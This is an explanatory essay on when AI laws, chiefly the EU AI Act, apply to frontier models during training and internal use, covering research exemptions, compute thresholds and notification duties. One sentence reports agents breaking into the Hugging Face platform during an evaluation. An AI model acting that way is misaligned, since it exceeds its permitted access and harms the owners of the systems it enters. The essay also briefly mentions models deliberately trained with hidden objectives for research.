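# Research exemptions and the gap between training and deployment in AI laws

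## How a frontier model is made and when AI laws apply

AI laws differ in when they start to apply. A company may work on a large model for a year before anyone outside can use it, and most laws written for such models place their main duties near the end of that year, when the company sells the model, publishes it or opens it to customers. Some of these laws also contain a research exemption, which excludes research, or models made for research, from the law. Because of the late start and the exemptions, a company can use a very capable model internally while few legal duties apply.

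A legal duty's trigger is the event that makes the duty apply. The trigger can be starting to train a model, passing a set amount of computation, using the model inside the company, or releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, and a bill in the US Congress, and finds that such rules concentrate on systems that people outside the company can use. All of these measures concern frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their day. How companies make these models determines what a late trigger leaves out.

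### From small experiments to release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. Most companies keep the details of their runs private, but the K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, published nearly everything about six models it built at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, including the data, the code and saved versions from every stage. The largest has about 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23.6 billion of them, the "active" ones, for any one token (a word or part of a word).

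Mistakes in the main run are expensive, so the team first settled its key choices through experiments on much smaller models. One choice was the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments of its parameters. The team trained small models of three sizes with two batch sizes each and tried nine learning rates for every combination. Based on the results, it halved the batch size it had planned for the large model. Such experiments use a tiny fraction of the final run's computation, but they affect the resulting model a good deal.

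The next step is pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of the training run. The K2 model learned to predict the next token from 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. At the largest companies, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of AI risk.

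Developers can test a model before its training ends. The K2 Team saved a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, about every 250 steps of a 450,000-step run, and usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. That makes roughly 90 versions of the model that someone could load and test before pre-training ended. A rule requiring tests during training could apply to such checkpoints.

After pre-training, the team trained the model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, which also taught it to handle much longer documents. The team then began post-training, which shapes what a model does with its knowledge. It used reinforcement learning to make five specialist copies of the model, for fields such as search and scientific reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour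 more likely. The team then merged the five copies back into one model, which took a few minutes, and finished with a round of training on worked demonstrations. All the post-training took 13.3 days, so a model's abilities can change a good deal between two quarterly reports to a regulator.

Testing can happen at several points in this order. The K2 Team evaluated its models throughout, but put its safety check at the end, after post-training. Other developers also typically alternate between post-training and tests until they are satisfied with the results.

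Internal use, which many authors call internal deployment, is any use of a model by the company that built it, before release or without one. It can start as soon as the model is good enough to be useful. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development because the system already performs tasks and produces value, although only for its maker. Internal use can last for months or indefinitely. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, and a company may also never release a model.

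The internal version often differs from what customers later see. It may not have been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it may have permission to change experimental code or launch new training runs, which no outside customer would get. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

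Release means making the model available to people outside the company. Some developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Others keep the parameters on their own computers and let customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. After release, developers continue to fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools and fix faults that users find, usually without repeating pre-training. The model that customers use a year later may therefore differ a lot from the one the company first tested.

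### Why the duties sit at the market

European law has long been clear that safety duties for products such as toys and pressure vessels begin when the product reaches the market. *The Blue Guide* (Deli-Vidács, 2024), a European Commission presentation on these rules, traces their history. Early legislation was very detailed. A 1985 reform limited the law to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to voluntary standards, and the New Legislative Framework of 2008 gave the system common terms and procedures. The central term is "placing on the market", which means the first time a business supplies a product for distribution or use in the Union, whether for money or free of charge.

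Trade is part of the reason for choosing that moment, because the rules exist to let goods cross borders as well as to keep people safe. After a 1979 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, a member state could block goods from another member state only if they failed essential requirements, so the question of safety came up when the goods entered. The moment is also convenient. The product is finished, so it can be tested as a whole, and it is on sale, so inspectors can find it. There is also a date, which determines which version of the requirements each individual product must meet, as the European Commission explains in its advice to manufacturers.

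Product law deals with the danger a product poses once it leaves the factory. A faulty pressure vessel in the factory yard threatens the people who work there, but other laws protect them. EU product law therefore does not treat goods in a manufacturer's warehouse, or a prototype that the manufacturer hands over for testing, as being on the market. It also does not apply to products that a manufacturer makes for its own use, unless the law on that kind of product covers own use, as the EU's machinery directive does.

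The EU deliberately adopted this approach for AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the AI Act as a module within the New Legislative Framework and traces terms such as "provider" and "placing on the market" to the 2008 legislation. According to its first recital, the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market through uniform rules for the development, marketing and use of AI systems (European Union, 2024). Although the recital mentions development, it does not determine when the Act applies. The older terms also had to be interpreted broadly to cover models that stay on their maker's computers. The Commission's guidelines count access through an API as placing on the market, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports. For AI systems, the Act also covers "putting into service", which includes supply for the provider's own use, and lawyers still disagree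 about how far that phrase applies inside a laboratory.

American lawmakers had no such framework to build on, yet the two state laws that Kwon and Casper examined also define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, with some separate duties for internal use. Kwon and Casper attribute the similarity to assumptions that AI laws inherited from product regulation: that companies first develop a product and then deploy it, that risk comes from use by outsiders, and that duties should therefore apply when the product enters the market. A model that helps write the code for its successor fits these assumptions badly because it is in use and part of development at the same time.

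Updates are also hard to fit into the product model. Under EU product law, a software change makes a product legally new if the change alters the product's function, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, it changes or raises the hazard, and someone then supplies the product again or puts it into service. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that this test works for separate software patches but not for a system whose behaviour keeps changing slightly.

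Some safety laws apply well before a product reaches the market, so that authorities can examine a dangerous activity while it is going on. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and to medicines, where companies must send the regulator trial protocols and results before and during testing.

### Five kinds of duty

AI laws differ in what they require as well as in when they apply. At any stage of a model's life, a law can impose one of five levels of duty, from none to a requirement to obtain official consent.

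- None: the developer may go ahead without telling anyone.
- Notify: the developer must tell an authority a fact, for example that a model exists or that its training has passed a certain size.
- Document: the developer must write down how it built and tested the model, and keep the record, publish it or hand it over.
- Assess and reduce risk: the developer must look for dangers and do something about those it finds.
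- Obtain permission: the developer must wait until an authority agrees.

The last two can overlap. EU law generally lets manufacturers assess their own products when the risk is low to medium, but riskier products may need an assessment by an independent body. If the manufacturer cannot sell without that body's certificate, the assessment works much like a permit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a clearer form of permission, a "release gate" at which regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise the deployment of a high-risk model, and could require more tests or further training first. The proposal also allows for evaluations during the training run.

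A duty that applies only on release can also affect how a developer trains a model. If a law requires documents about the training data at release, a developer that plans to release the model will keep records from the first day. If the developer never releases the model, the duty never arises. Pistillo warns against confusing whether a law covers a model that stays inside the company with what the developer of a covered model must do before release. A law can set strict duties before release and still leave unclear whether it covers internal models.

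### An example lab

An invented case makes it easier to compare the laws. A lab in San Francisco trains a model with 10^12 (one trillion) active parameters on 5 × 10^13 (fifty trillion) tokens. The usual rule of thumb for the computation this takes is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, every active parameter costs about two arithmetic operations to produce the prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The result is

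6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP,

where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By the same rule, pre-training the largest K2 model took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, some 140 times less.

Pre-training lasts 120 days at a constant rate, so the lab adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day and matches the compute used to pre-train the K2 model in about 20 hours. The total reaches 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs to its most advanced class, on day 4. It reaches 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law SB 53, on day 40. Days and months in the table count from the start of pre-training.

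| Time | What happens | Total pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Pre-training starts | 0 |
| Day 4 | The run passes the EU figure | 10^25 FLOP |
| Day 40 | The run passes the California figure | 10^26 FLOP |
| Day 120 | Pre-training ends; post-training and testing follow | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Month 6 | Internal use starts | |
| Month 12 | Release in the United States | |
| Month 14 | Release in the EU | |

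The six months of internal use match the history of GPT-4, but other parts of the example are simplified. Real runs break down and restart from an earlier checkpoint, as the K2 Team's did, and post-training adds computation that the table leaves out. Month 6 is the most artificial date. Kwon and Casper observe that staff may gradually move from trying a model out to relying on it, with no moment that anyone would call deployment, but a law triggered by internal use has to start applying at some point.

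The lab chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training, so it can calculate on day 0 that it will pass 10^26 FLOP on day 40. A law that counts planned computation can therefore impose a duty weeks earlier than one that counts only completed computation.

Which laws bind the lab at each of four dates, what must it do, and could anyone make it stop? On day 0, the lab has a plan and a data set but no working model. On day 40, it has done a third of pre-training and has 80 days left. In month 6, its own researchers begin to work with the model every day. In month 12, the first American customers begin to use it.

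## What the EU AI Act leaves out: research and unreleased models

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has three clauses that exempt research, and lawyers disagree about what most of the key terms in them mean. For a company that trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house, however, these clauses matter less than when the Act starts to apply. It applies to a general-purpose AI model once the provider places it on the market, and a model used only by the provider's own staff may never meet that condition.

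### Three clauses about research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model until the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act doesn't name these exemptions, so Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, call Article 2(6) the scientific-use exemption and Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption.

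Suppose a company uses a finished model, A, to write the training code for a new model, B. The development-phase exemption covers the work on B, because nobody has yet sold B or put it to use. A is already in use, so only the scientific-use exemption could cover it, and only if the company built A for science and uses it for nothing else.

The remaining clause is in Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models therefore do not apply to a model in that phase, however large it is. The research does not have to be scientific, so commercial prototypes are also excluded.

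The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede and explain its articles, guide courts but are not binding. Recital 97 limits the exception in Article 3(63) to models that the developer uses for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. Recital 109 seems to widen the scientific-use exemption, because it exempts people who develop *or* use models for scientific research, while Article 2(6) requires both. On that reading, a company could build a model for sale and still avoid the duties for as long as it used the model for science. Pistillo rejects this reading because, under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a recital cannot override an article.

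Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, think that general-purpose models have their own research exceptions, in Article 3(63) and recitals 97 and 109, and that Articles 2(6) and 2(8) may not apply to these models. They point out that both articles mention "AI models" but not general-purpose ones. Their reading is open to doubt, since a general-purpose AI model is ordinarily understood to be an AI model, and Pistillo applies both articles to such models. The lack of clarity probably has to do with how the exemptions were added. According to Wernick and Meding, legislators added them during the negotiations after critics complained that early drafts had none, and nobody had assessed how the Act would affect academic research.

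### What the development-phase exemption adds

The legal scholar Michèle Finck has raised a puzzle about Article 2(8). A provider's duties start when it places a model on the market or puts a system into service, so an exemption for everything before that seems to exempt nothing. Pistillo more or less accepts this and treats the clause as a restatement of the Act's scope, not a real exception to it.

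The clause may still have some effect, because parts of the Act do not depend on a provider putting a system on the market. The Act's ban on certain practices, such as social scoring, covers use as well as sale. Without Article 2(8), a team could break the law just by testing a banned technique in its own laboratory. Wernick and Meding believe that it could do so even with Article 2(8), because they think the research exemptions do not extend to the bans. Their view is hard to reconcile with the opening words of both exemptions, which exclude research from the whole Regulation.

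Article 2(8) may also limit how far back a provider's duties go, although some duties, such as notification and assessing risks over a model's whole life, apply to the training of a model that later goes on sale in the EU. Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption covers everything from early experiments to post-training or only part of that work.

The last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, so the Act can apply to such a test before the product is on the market. A real-world test is a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The developer needs approval from the authorities and consent from the participants. Meszaros and colleagues note that the Act sets out this procedure but does not define "real-world conditions".

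The main example from Meszaros and colleagues is a device that silently records what doctors and patients say in a hospital room and sends the recordings to a laboratory, where the developer's model makes predictions that no doctor sees. If the developer intends the model for diagnosis, this may already be a real-world test, because the model is doing the job it is meant for. If the developer is only checking the data link or the effect of background noise, the work may still count as development. Meszaros and colleagues also describe how a developer might deliberately obscure this distinction, for instance by feeding live data into a supposed simulation, or by splitting a product into several systems and declaring only one of them for testing. They think doing so would probably break the Act if it affected people in the EU.

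AI agents make it harder to tell where laboratory testing ends. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The Act's detailed testing rules are of limited help because they concern "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices, machinery and systems for hiring, education or policing. An agent that writes software for its own developer usually falls outside this category.

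Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act's rules on real-world testing. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed letting developers of more kinds of high-risk products test them outside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for trying out new systems. Such a change matters a good deal to a maker of medical devices but has little bearing on a company whose researchers use a coding model in their own work.

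### Scientific or product-oriented research

Recital 25 of the EU AI Act cites respect for the freedom of science as a reason for the exemptions, and it separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research. A company doing product-oriented research is exempt only until it puts the resulting system into service or on the market. A tool built and used purely for science stays exempt even in daily use. The distinction therefore determines whether the Act applies when a company keeps using a finished research model, but the Act defines neither kind of research. Meszaros and colleagues point out that EU law in general has no agreed definition of scientific research either.

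Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which also treats the two kinds of research differently. REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Conditions are "controlled" if the laboratory limits the exposure of people and the environment to the substance, for example by letting only qualified staff handle it and collecting the waste. REACH defines product and process orientated research as scientific development that relates to a product or to the further development of a substance. Examples in the European Chemicals Agency's guidance include laboratory experiments and routine quality control for the scientific kind, and scaling up a production process in a pilot plant for the product-oriented kind.

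Pistillo takes two criteria from this, scale and purpose. By these criteria, AI research is scientific if it is done under controlled conditions and at laboratory scale, and is not aimed at stronger models, new products or a better training process.

Models built for interpretability research, which tries to work out what computations a model performs, easily qualify for the exemption in Article 2(6). Pistillo's example is a set of small models that OpenAI built to be studied. OpenAI trained them with an architecture similar to GPT-2's, forcing most of their parameters to zero so that the remaining computations would be easier to tell apart. Pistillo puts "model organisms" in the same group. These are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, to see whether they can detect or remove it. Researchers who study their company's main commercial model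 cannot rely on Article 2(6) for that model, because the company did not develop it specifically for science.

A company would find it much harder to claim the research exemption for a model that automates AI research. Pistillo counts better use of graphics chips, and training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems, as product-oriented work. A model that mainly does such work fails the purpose test. It probably also fails the scale test if it can start large training runs. If the company also plans to sell the model, as frontier developers usually do with their best models, scientific research was never its sole purpose.

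The company could argue that scientific research can be very large in scale. The paper that announced the Higgs boson, from an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, had around 3,000 authors. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum by Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that employs Pistillo, says the Commission might accept AI research on that scale as scientific. Recital 159 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, also supports a broad view, since it counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research.

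Scale looks like a weaker criterion than purpose. REACH measures tonnes because a larger quantity of a chemical usually means more exposure. Computation could play a similar role for AI, but the Act's research clauses set no threshold in FLOP, so a court would have to invent one. Purpose, however, is hard to prove. Pistillo gives the example of a model that devises a new way for machines to learn. The company might publish the result as science and then use it to build its next generation of models.

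The wording of Article 2(6) also leaves a gap because it refers to "AI systems *or* AI models". Pistillo asks what happens if a company builds a system for scientific research around a general model that it did not develop for that purpose. The "or" might be enough to exempt the system, or even the model inside it. A company could then add tools for safety experiments to its commercial model and describe the combination as a scientific instrument.

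Suppose a university trains a model to analyse cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory, so the model is exempt. Two years later a start-up sells it to hospitals, and under recital 25 the Act applies from that point. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether the model then loses its exemption retroactively. The recital does not imply that it does, since the duty to comply comes with the sale. But the start-up may still need training-data records that the university never had to keep. In *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) ask whether someone would have to check a trained model all the way back to its origin, which they consider impossible.

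Meszaros and colleagues consider the opposite change of plan, in which developers start building a system to detect skin cancer in patients but decide halfway through to finish it for research only. Read literally, Article 2(6) does not exempt the system because its developers did not make it solely for science, even though nobody ever uses it for anything else. A university that buys a commercial diagnostic tool and uses it only for research gets no exemption either.

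Universities may also trigger the Act well before any sale. Wernick and Meding observe that Article 2(6) exempts putting a system into service but does not mention placing it on the market. Researchers routinely upload models to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face when they publish a paper, and even a free download can count as placing a model on the market. The universities' best argument is that this is not a "commercial activity", which the definition requires. Under the Commission's guide to product law, that depends on the circumstances of each case, including the regularity of the supply and the supplier's intentions. Wernick and Meding do not think the argument is safe to rely on. They advise researchers to publish only the model, not a working system, and to restrict its use to research, but they admit that this advice does not work well for general-purpose models.

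### Calling it research to escape the Act

Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, worries that companies will use the research exemption for regulatory arbitrage, arranging their affairs so that a lighter rule applies. She made this argument in 2023 about the proposed Act, not the final text. According to Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), the announcement of a talk she gave on it, modern research involves many public and private organisations, and the proposal took no account of this. In *YSEC Yearbook of Socio-Economic Constitutions 2023*, the volume that contains her chapter, Gill-Pedro and Moberg (2024) describe the danger that private companies will work with public institutions to benefit from exemptions that legislators meant for public goods such as the growth of knowledge.

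The final wording partly addresses this worry, because "sole purpose" is a strict condition that a joint project does not clearly satisfy if a company hopes to make money from it. But someone has to establish the purpose, and Meszaros and colleagues note that original intentions are difficult to prove and can change during a project. Some public funders even require a commercial partner for research with no planned product.

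Companies have a reason to use the research exemption to avoid the Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 per system and add as much as 17% to development costs. The heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, so a company would rather stay within the letter of the law than break it openly. The paper's best-known precedent is Japan's use of the scientific research exemption in the International Whaling Commission's rules to kill about 330 whales a year. The paper also mentions American patent cases in which several defendants claimed an exemption for experimental use while trying to earn money. They lost, which suggests that courts can recognize a false claim of research if a case reaches them.

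Evidence of such behaviour under the AI Act itself is still thin, so Yew and colleagues rely on evidence from other fields. Academics often have the opposite complaint. Bizzaro and Napolitano expect the unclear exemptions to discourage honest research, especially at small institutions without compliance staff. They compare the exemptions with the GDPR's special research rules, which they think have mostly produced paperwork. Both complaints can be right, because a small university with no lawyers will tend to read an unclear exemption narrowly, while a large company can afford to defend a generous reading.

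A frontier company does not have to show that its model serves science if the Act's duties for models have not started to apply, so it needs the research label less than this debate suggests.

### Systems and models in internal use

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as an interface. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. This omission is the main reason internal use is so hard to classify.

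Pistillo finds four routes by which the Act might reach a system that never leaves the company:

1. The company puts the system into service. Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use in the Union" for the system's intended purpose. If a developer gives its European staff an internal coding agent, that is arguably own use, and the agent's intended purpose is whatever the developer had in mind. Wernick and Meding also think that the term covers in-house use.
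2. The company places the system on the market. The definition requires supply for use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, and a 2023 EU regulation on deforestation uses a similar phrase for goods that a trader uses in its own business. Pistillo has doubts about this route himself, since it would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.
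3. The company is a "deployer", the Act's word for anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers who are established or located in the Union. The European staff of an American developer could bring it within the Act in this way.
4. Someone uses the system's output in the Union. Article 2(1)(c) applies to providers and deployers in other countries when this happens. Pistillo imagines a developer that runs an AI research agent abroad and sends the results to its staff in Europe.

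The own-use route is the most convincing of the four because the Act's definition mentions own use. But all four routes concern AI systems, and the Act places few duties on most systems. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, and an agent that writes training code would not normally be one. The main question for a frontier developer is whether the duties for general-purpose models apply, particularly those for systemic-risk models, which include assessing and reducing serious risks.

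Pistillo's argument for this depends on recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A frontier company connects its model to code, computers and internal documents, because the model could not do much research otherwise, and this makes the model part of a system. Once European staff start using that system, the company has put it into service in the Union, so the model counts as being on the market. The model duties then apply months before release. A model that nobody has built into a working system would still be outside the Act.

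Pistillo also argues that if internal general-purpose models were exempt along with the systems built on them, the Act would cover a company's internal systems only when they used narrower models, which are usually less dangerous. That would be a strange result for a law about risk. He concedes that legislators might have wanted it, since some lawyers see the duties for models as a lighter version of the duties for systems.

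Weil, another commentator on the Act, disagrees and considers internal use generally out of scope. The articles strongly support this view. Article 2(1)(a) uses "putting into service" for systems but omits it for models in the same sentence, and Article 3(63) excludes models in research and development from the definition. Pistillo's reliance on recital 97 is also a little awkward, because he sets aside recital 109 on the ground that a recital cannot override an article. He argues that recital 97 only explains what an article means, and the Court of Justice does allow recitals to do that. The two sides mainly disagree about whether recital 97 explains Article 2(1)(a) or extends it.

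Under Recital 97, the model duties also do not apply if a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. This supports Weil and considerably limits Pistillo's argument, though Pistillo quotes the sentence only in a footnote. The exemption applies "in any case", so a provider can presumably rely on it even after building the model into a system.

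The recital also states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. "Always" could mean that the allowance for internal processes is not available to these models, or only that no other exception applies to them once they are on the market. The recital then leaves models used only for research before market placement outside the definition. Wernick and Meding read this as a research exception for systemic-risk models, and they ask how a general-purpose model could ever have prototyping as its sole purpose.

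The Commission takes a position between Pistillo and Weil. Its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market, if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others or if they affect people's rights. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, but the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so its test is the best available guide to how they would be applied in practice.

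The test is fairly easy to apply in some cases. A model that screens job applicants affects their rights, and so does one that decides whose account to suspend. A model that summarises meetings for the finance department neither affects anyone's rights nor is essential to a service. The test works badly for automated AI research, which is the most important case. A company can sell its current chatbot without the internal model that is designing the next one, so the internal model does not seem essential to any current service. But if the same model also maintains the chatbot's software and nobody else could keep up with the work, the Commission could reasonably argue that it is essential.

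### Staff and servers in California

Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers wherever they are established, but each of Pistillo's routes requires a connection with the Union: the provider's own use there, supply on its market, a deployer located there, or output that someone uses there. On a plain reading, an American company whose staff, computers and results all stay in California has none of these connections. Pistillo says it remains unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union" and "on the Union market".

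Where the users are probably matters more than where the servers are. An engineer in Dublin who sends requests to a data centre in Oregon is using the system in Ireland. The Commission's test could also cover the internal model when everyone who works with it is in California, if the model is essential to a chatbot that the company already sells in Europe.

Applying the Act to internal models because their output is used in the Union has the least certain limits. Under recital 12, output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and program code is surely content. If an internal model writes code in San Francisco that later runs in a product in Madrid, its output is arguably used in the Union. Meszaros and colleagues favour a broad reading of the Act's territorial scope, at least where a system affects individuals in the EU. Taken to its limit, a broad reading would cover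 almost any internal model at a company with European customers. Pistillo makes a narrower claim, about only research results that the company shares with staff in Europe. Even a successful argument about output would bring the system under the Act, but not necessarily the model, because recital 97 still requires the provider to put the system into service or make it available on the market.

The Act is also harder to enforce when a model is tested outside the EU. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a Belgian company that collects data in Belgium and hires an Indian firm to test its model on patients in India, where European authorities would struggle to check anything.

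### The example lab in month 6

During pre-training, on days 0 and 40, the development-phase exemption and the exception in Article 3(63) cover the lab's model, apart from any duties that follow from the planned EU release. When internal use starts in month 6, the model is far above the compute threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. However, that presumption applies only to general-purpose models, and the lab can argue that its model is not one yet.

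Article 2(6) will not help the lab much, because it exempts only models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and the lab trained its model to sell it. Whether the Act applies depends on who uses the model and for what.

| Use in month 6 | Does the Act cover the system? | Do the duties for models apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, servers and results all in California; research only | Probably not | Probably not |
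| Ten engineers in Dublin also use the model as a coding agent | Probably, as own use in the Union | Disputed: yes for Pistillo, generally no for Weil |
| The model also decides which European users of an older product lose their accounts | Yes, through its output in the Union | Probably, under the Commission's test |

In the first row, the lab can use its most capable model for months without that use creating any EU duties. In the second, a handful of employees using the model might make the duties for systemic-risk models apply eight months earlier, at the start of internal use rather than at the European release. If the lab's lawyers thought Pistillo's argument might succeed, the lab could turn off access for the Dublin office until the release.

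## EU duties that begin during training

The example lab plans to release its model in the EU in month 14. The European Commission thinks this plan creates duties before training starts. The lab must tell the Commission how much computation it expects to use, and from the first day of pre-training it must look for serious risks and reduce them. These duties are hard to reconcile with the Act's exclusion of research and development before a model reaches the market. Some of them are in the Act, while others are only in the Commission's guidelines or in a code that companies can choose to sign.

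### When a model's life begins

Under Recital 114 of the Act, providers of systemic-risk models should continuously assess and reduce systemic risks over a model's entire lifecycle. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm in the EU, for example to public health or security. Under Recital 115, providers should also protect the model and its physical infrastructure throughout the lifecycle. The Act does not define when a lifecycle begins, but paragraphs 22 to 32 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this.

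The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run. Smaller experiments before that, such as the K2 Team's tests of batch sizes, would fall outside it. Any later work the provider does on the model, before or after release, counts as work on the same model. The lab's checkpoint on day 40, its internal version in month 6 and its product in month 14 are therefore one model. A company that already sells a model in the EU would find it hard to argue that a further-trained version in its laboratory is a separate research project.

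Under Article 52(1) of the Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. Companies reserve their chips well before a large run, so they can usually tell in advance whether they will pass that figure. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the run starts and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. Otherwise, they should keep track of their computation during training and for the rest of the model's life, because later training could still take the total over 10^25.

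### The example lab's notice

The notice can be very short. The Commission asks for the estimated computation in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. It does not ask for the training data, the model's design or a testing plan.

In general, a company counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes post-training and generating synthetic training data that is not publicly available, even the samples the company discards. If a company merges several specialist copies into one model, as the K2 Team did, it counts the training of every copy. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments that only taught its staff something, and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers.

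Suppose that the lab's training data includes text written by an older model with 10^11 active parameters. The older model produced 10^13 tokens, and the lab discarded half of them. At two operations per active parameter for each token, this adds 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP, with the discarded half included. Suppose also that the lab plans to spend 3 × 10^25 FLOP on post-training. The total is

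3 × 10^26 + 2 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^25 ≈ 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate within 30%, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 4.3 × 10^26, far above the threshold in either case.

If the lab finishes its estimate on day 0, the notice is due by day 14. By then the run has used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the notification threshold. If the lab already knew that the run would cross the threshold when it reserved its chips six weeks earlier, the notice was due four weeks before training began. The Act does not specify whether a company "knows" this when an engineer calculates the compute or when the board approves the budget.

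The lab does not have to wait for a reply. It may also argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, and support this with forecasts of test results. The Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason, and the lab's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the lab sends no notice, the Commission can classify the model as presenting systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the lab.

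In *The EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Slaughter and May criticises how the Commission counts training computation. A "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher" and can take over many of its abilities, but the computation used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total. A company could therefore train a very large teacher for internal use only and sell a student that stays below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission could still designate the student as a systemic-risk model because of its abilities, but it would have to learn of them by some means other than the computation count.

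### Tests and security before release

Article 55 sets the main duties for systemic-risk models. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The systemic risks include those from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that the evaluations must take place before the model first goes on the market. A developer could meet this deadline by running them all in the last month before release.

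*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is more specific about timing. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory first writes a framework for managing systemic risk. Measure 1.1 requires the signatory to approve this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Within five business days of approval, the signatory must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

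Under Measure 1.2, signatories also run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. These evaluations do not have to meet the Code's full quality standards, but a worrying result can require a full risk assessment. Each signatory chooses its own trigger points and must justify the choice in its framework. It may define them by time, computation, stage of development or the tools the model can use.

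The choice makes a large difference. If the example lab tests its model at 10^25 FLOP and every time the total doubles, it tests on days 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Pre-training would end before the next doubling, so the lab would do nearly half of the computation after its last test. Weekly tests would avoid this, and the lab has checkpoints to run them on. But a lab could propose a single test at the end of pre-training, and the AI Office would have to argue that this was not "appropriate".

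Measure 4.2 goes further than anything in Article 55. Signatories commit to proceed with development, release or use only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. They use their own criteria, usually a series of capability levels, and must add a safety margin for errors in testing. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must withhold or withdraw the model from the market as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. Read plainly, this could oblige a company to pause a training run, but the company judges the risks itself and does not need an outsider to agree.

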